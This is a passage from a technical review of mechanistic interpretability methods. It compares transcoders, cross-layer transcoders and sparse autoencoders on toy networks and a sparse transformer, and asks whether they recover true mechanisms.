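Olah's remedy is to add the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. In the example the difference is 6, one for each wrong entry. Computing a full Jacobian for a large layer would be very expensive, but there is a cheap estimate. For a random vector $v$ whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1,

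$$\lVert J_{\text{layer}}-J_{\text{transcoder}}\rVert_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert J_{\text{layer}}\,v-J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\rVert^2,$$

so it is enough to compare how the two react to small changes in random directions. In the toy model this removed the memorising latent, although the three ordinary latents stayed slightly rotated.

Slopes are useful to examine because they leave out differences that don't affect the mechanism. The Jacobian of a ReLU layer, the matrix of its slopes, is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each active neuron, made from that neuron's input and output weights. Reordering the neurons doesn't change this sum, and neither does doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights.

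Training a transcoder to match a layer's Jacobian has two weaknesses. First, the transcoder can use latents with large weights and very negative biases, which are barely active but have steep slopes. These latents correct the Jacobian with little loss of sparsity, but they don't make the mechanism right. A penalty closer to a plain count of active latents makes this workaround harder. Second, if a real layer stores features in superposition, a perfect match isn't desirable. A feature spread over ten neurons also brings in small slopes from the other features those neurons help to represent, and a good explanation should leave these slopes out.

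*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured how closely transcoders match the Jacobians of layers in real models, using six public transcoders for versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the cosine between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original layer's was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than for a sparse selection of the layer's own neurons. Latents that closely resemble neurons accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's score, and the rest scored only about 0.1 in most layers. The comparison favours neurons because a layer's Jacobian is built from its neurons. Still, the latents that were supposed to improve on neurons seem to capture little of how these layers respond to small changes in their input.

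### Several steps turned into one

A memorising latent distorts one step of a computation. Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers, can remove a step altogether. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a hand-built network for the logical function

$$(a \text{ XOR } b)\ \text{AND}\ (c \text{ XOR } d),$$

where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The network has two MLP layers. The first has four neurons,

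$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

and the second has one,

$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

One of $e$ and $f$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and both are 0 if $a$ and $b$ match. The other pair works the same way, so the sum in the second layer is 2 when both pairs differ, and $i$ is 1 only in that case.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second layer. Eight latents in the first layer served as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values ($e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$) and the final answer ($i$). The other four detected cases in which one pair matched, and cancelled what didn't apply. Someone who read this as a circuit would wrongly conclude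 that the inputs determine $i$ directly and that the intermediate values play no part in it. Transcoders trained separately for each layer correctly showed the role of the intermediate values. The second one took its input from all four and was active only when the answer was true.

The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. Activating a new latent in the second layer increases the number of active latents, but a first-layer latent that is already active can also write to the second layer without increasing that number. Some versions also penalise the length of what a latent writes, but they usually join its outputs for all layers into one long vector. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{1+1+1+1}=2$. If four separate latents each wrote a vector of length 1 to one layer, their lengths would add up to 4.

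Adding up the lengths for each layer instead would make the penalties equal. The researchers consider this the most promising change, though someone who tried it informally on another model, Qwen 3, saw little difference in how activity was spread over the layers. Another option is to let each latent write only to the next few layers.

If the same thing happens in language models, cross-layer transcoders should place too much of the computation in early layers. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Separate transcoders for each layer, trained together in the same way, had similar numbers of active latents across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the influence on the model's answer came from latents in the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder. With separate transcoders, the influence built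 up steadily with depth.

The two methods also gave different accounts of how Gemma completes the MIT licence, a standard software licence that the model can recite. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" the next word is "sell". In the separate transcoders, two groups of late latents worked together to produce it. One promoted forms of the word "sell", and the other promoted present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The second group was active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 without. Turning it down made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". In a made-up licence, it shifted the predictions from present-tense verbs to forms such as "publishing" and "printing". The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to this group, and its graph suggested that the model had simply memorised the text.

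This suggests that the cross-layer transcoder left out a real step. But nobody knows Gemma's true circuit, and the separate transcoders may have added a step that isn't there. Different research groups also trained the two sets of transcoders for Gemma, so differences in training may explain some of the contrast. The GPT-2 comparison doesn't have this problem, but it shows only where the latents are active, not whether the circuit is wrong.

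A different objection is that a missing step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The logical network is a good place to consider this, because one can write a one-step rule for its answer that works far beyond the 16 training inputs:

$$i = \sum \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\pm(a-b)\pm(c-d)-3\big),$$

with one term for each of the four choices of signs. This agrees with the two-layer network for every combination of inputs between −1 and 1, fractions included. Outside that range the two can differ. With $a=1.5$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=0$, the network gives 0.5 and the rule gives 0. But if such inputs never occur, no test on inputs will reveal the difference.

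Changing a value partway through the network distinguishes it from the one-step rule. When $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, the network has $e=g=1$ and $i=1$. If we set $e$ to 0 between the two layers, the network's answer becomes 0, while the one-step rule still gives 1. Researchers draw circuits largely to predict the effects of such interventions, so anyone who raises the objection should count this as a failure of the rule. The objection still holds for someone who only wants to predict the network's answers from its inputs.

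### A language model with known neurons

These toy networks don't process language, and artificial activations don't come from a network. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), who also worked on the partly random SAEs, tried to narrow this gap in *Sparse Transformer* by training a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but on any token only the eight most active keep their values and the rest are set to zero. The layer's output is therefore exactly a sum of eight known directions, one for each active neuron.

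Its neurons are also fairly readable. In a test where a language model had to use a neuron's label to tell which passages activated it, these neurons scored 0.87, compared with 0.61 for those of a dense model that predicts text equally well and 0.5 for guessing. One neuron responds to loud noises, and another to the lesson at the end of a story. The drop in performance seems moderate at this scale. According to a formula fitted to 35 such models, making the layer about 2.3 times as wide compensates for cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8.

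Treating the neurons as the true parts, the researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active at once, the same numbers as the layer's neurons. For each neuron, they found the latent whose output direction was most similar to the neuron's. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE; random directions would score about 0.24. The transcoder also had a lower reconstruction error, 0.01 against 0.038. It still did better with 4 or 16 active latents, and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions of both methods.

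The SAE's poor result is surprising because the layer satisfies the SAE's assumptions exactly. Each output is a sum of eight directions from a fixed list of 8,192, and the SAE's dictionary has room for the whole list. But the SAE receives only the sum, a vector with 256 dimensions, and must infer which of the overlapping directions went into it. The transcoder receives the layer's input, which determines which neurons are active. Korznikov and colleagues argue that having to reproduce the layer's computation rules out many directions that would be good enough for rebuilding its output.

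This result is compatible with Olah's warning that transcoders carry a risk that SAEs don't, because a transcoder can match the true neurons better on average and still contain some latents that memorise repeated inputs. The test also suits transcoders unusually well, since the layer it uses is wide and has few active neurons, which is almost what a transcoder is. An ordinary MLP layer is narrower and has many more neurons active, so a transcoder can't simply copy it. Even on this test, the average cosine of 0.709 is well short of full recovery.

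The researchers also studied how polysemantic neurons arise by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the model's sparse layer of 8,192. Each sparse neuron's activity was associated mainly with about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron's with about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined four unrelated sparse neurons, including one for body parts and one for expressions of time. A dense neuron's weights also resembled a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons associated with it, with a cosine of about 0.6, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

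Elhage and colleagues had to write their features into the data by hand, so it is useful to see the same kind of mixing with features that a model learned from text. The result shows that a narrow layer made to imitate a wide one will mix the wide layer's parts, but not that the layers of ordinary models are imitations of wider, sparser ones. Running SAEs and transcoders on the dense copy would test them more directly, by checking whether they find the original 8,192 neurons.

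### How far the results carry over

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that failures on artificial data matter more than successes. SAEs rely on the assumption that features are directions that add up, which is true by construction in SynthSAEBench. If an SAE fails there, a false assumption can't be the cause, and there is little reason to expect better results on a real model, where the assumption may be false. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that making the features in their own data more realistic would only make the task harder.

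This holds only if the artificial data are easier than real activations in every important respect, and Korznikov and colleagues' data may not be, because their space is so crowded. Suppose an encoder had all 3,200 true directions and measured each feature with a dot product, as in the triangle with three arrows. If 20 features are present at strength 1, their overlaps with each absent feature produce a false reading, typically about $\sqrt{20/100}\approx0.45$ in size. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features would have readings above 1, which is the typical reading for a feature that is present. The same calculation for SynthSAEBench gives false readings of about $\sqrt{34/768}\approx0.21$, and almost certainly none above 1. Failure on the more crowded data is therefore weaker evidence about real models, unless real activations are equally crowded.

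Nobody knows how crowded the features in real language models are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the overlaps in SynthSAEBench are similar to what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but they say they can't know the right number of features or how strongly features depend on one another. The best support for their dataset is that it reproduces several patterns seen in SAEs for language models. In both, Matryoshka SAEs have good latents despite poor reconstruction, simple classifiers detect a concept better than SAE latents do, and allowing more latents to be active makes them detect more of a feature's appearances but also produce more false positives. These patterns make it more likely that SAEs fail on real models for the same reasons, but they don't show that a language model's features are like the artificial ones. Some features may not be single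 directions.

The toy results about transcoders prove that a method can give a false account of a known network, which refutes the idea that accurate outputs guarantee a correct mechanism. They don't show how often this happens in a language model. Training text contains many repeated passages and transcoder training favours sparsity, so the conditions for memorising latents are present. The lookup table result for the logical network is harder to extend to language models, because that table had to cover only 16 inputs. A table for a computation with many more possible inputs might need too many latents to be worth learning.

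The Sparse Transformer comes closest to a real model, but it is small and handles only ideas as simple as those in a children's story. Its designers also forced it to have sparse parts, so a method that looks for sparse parts is more likely to succeed on it than on a model not trained to have them.
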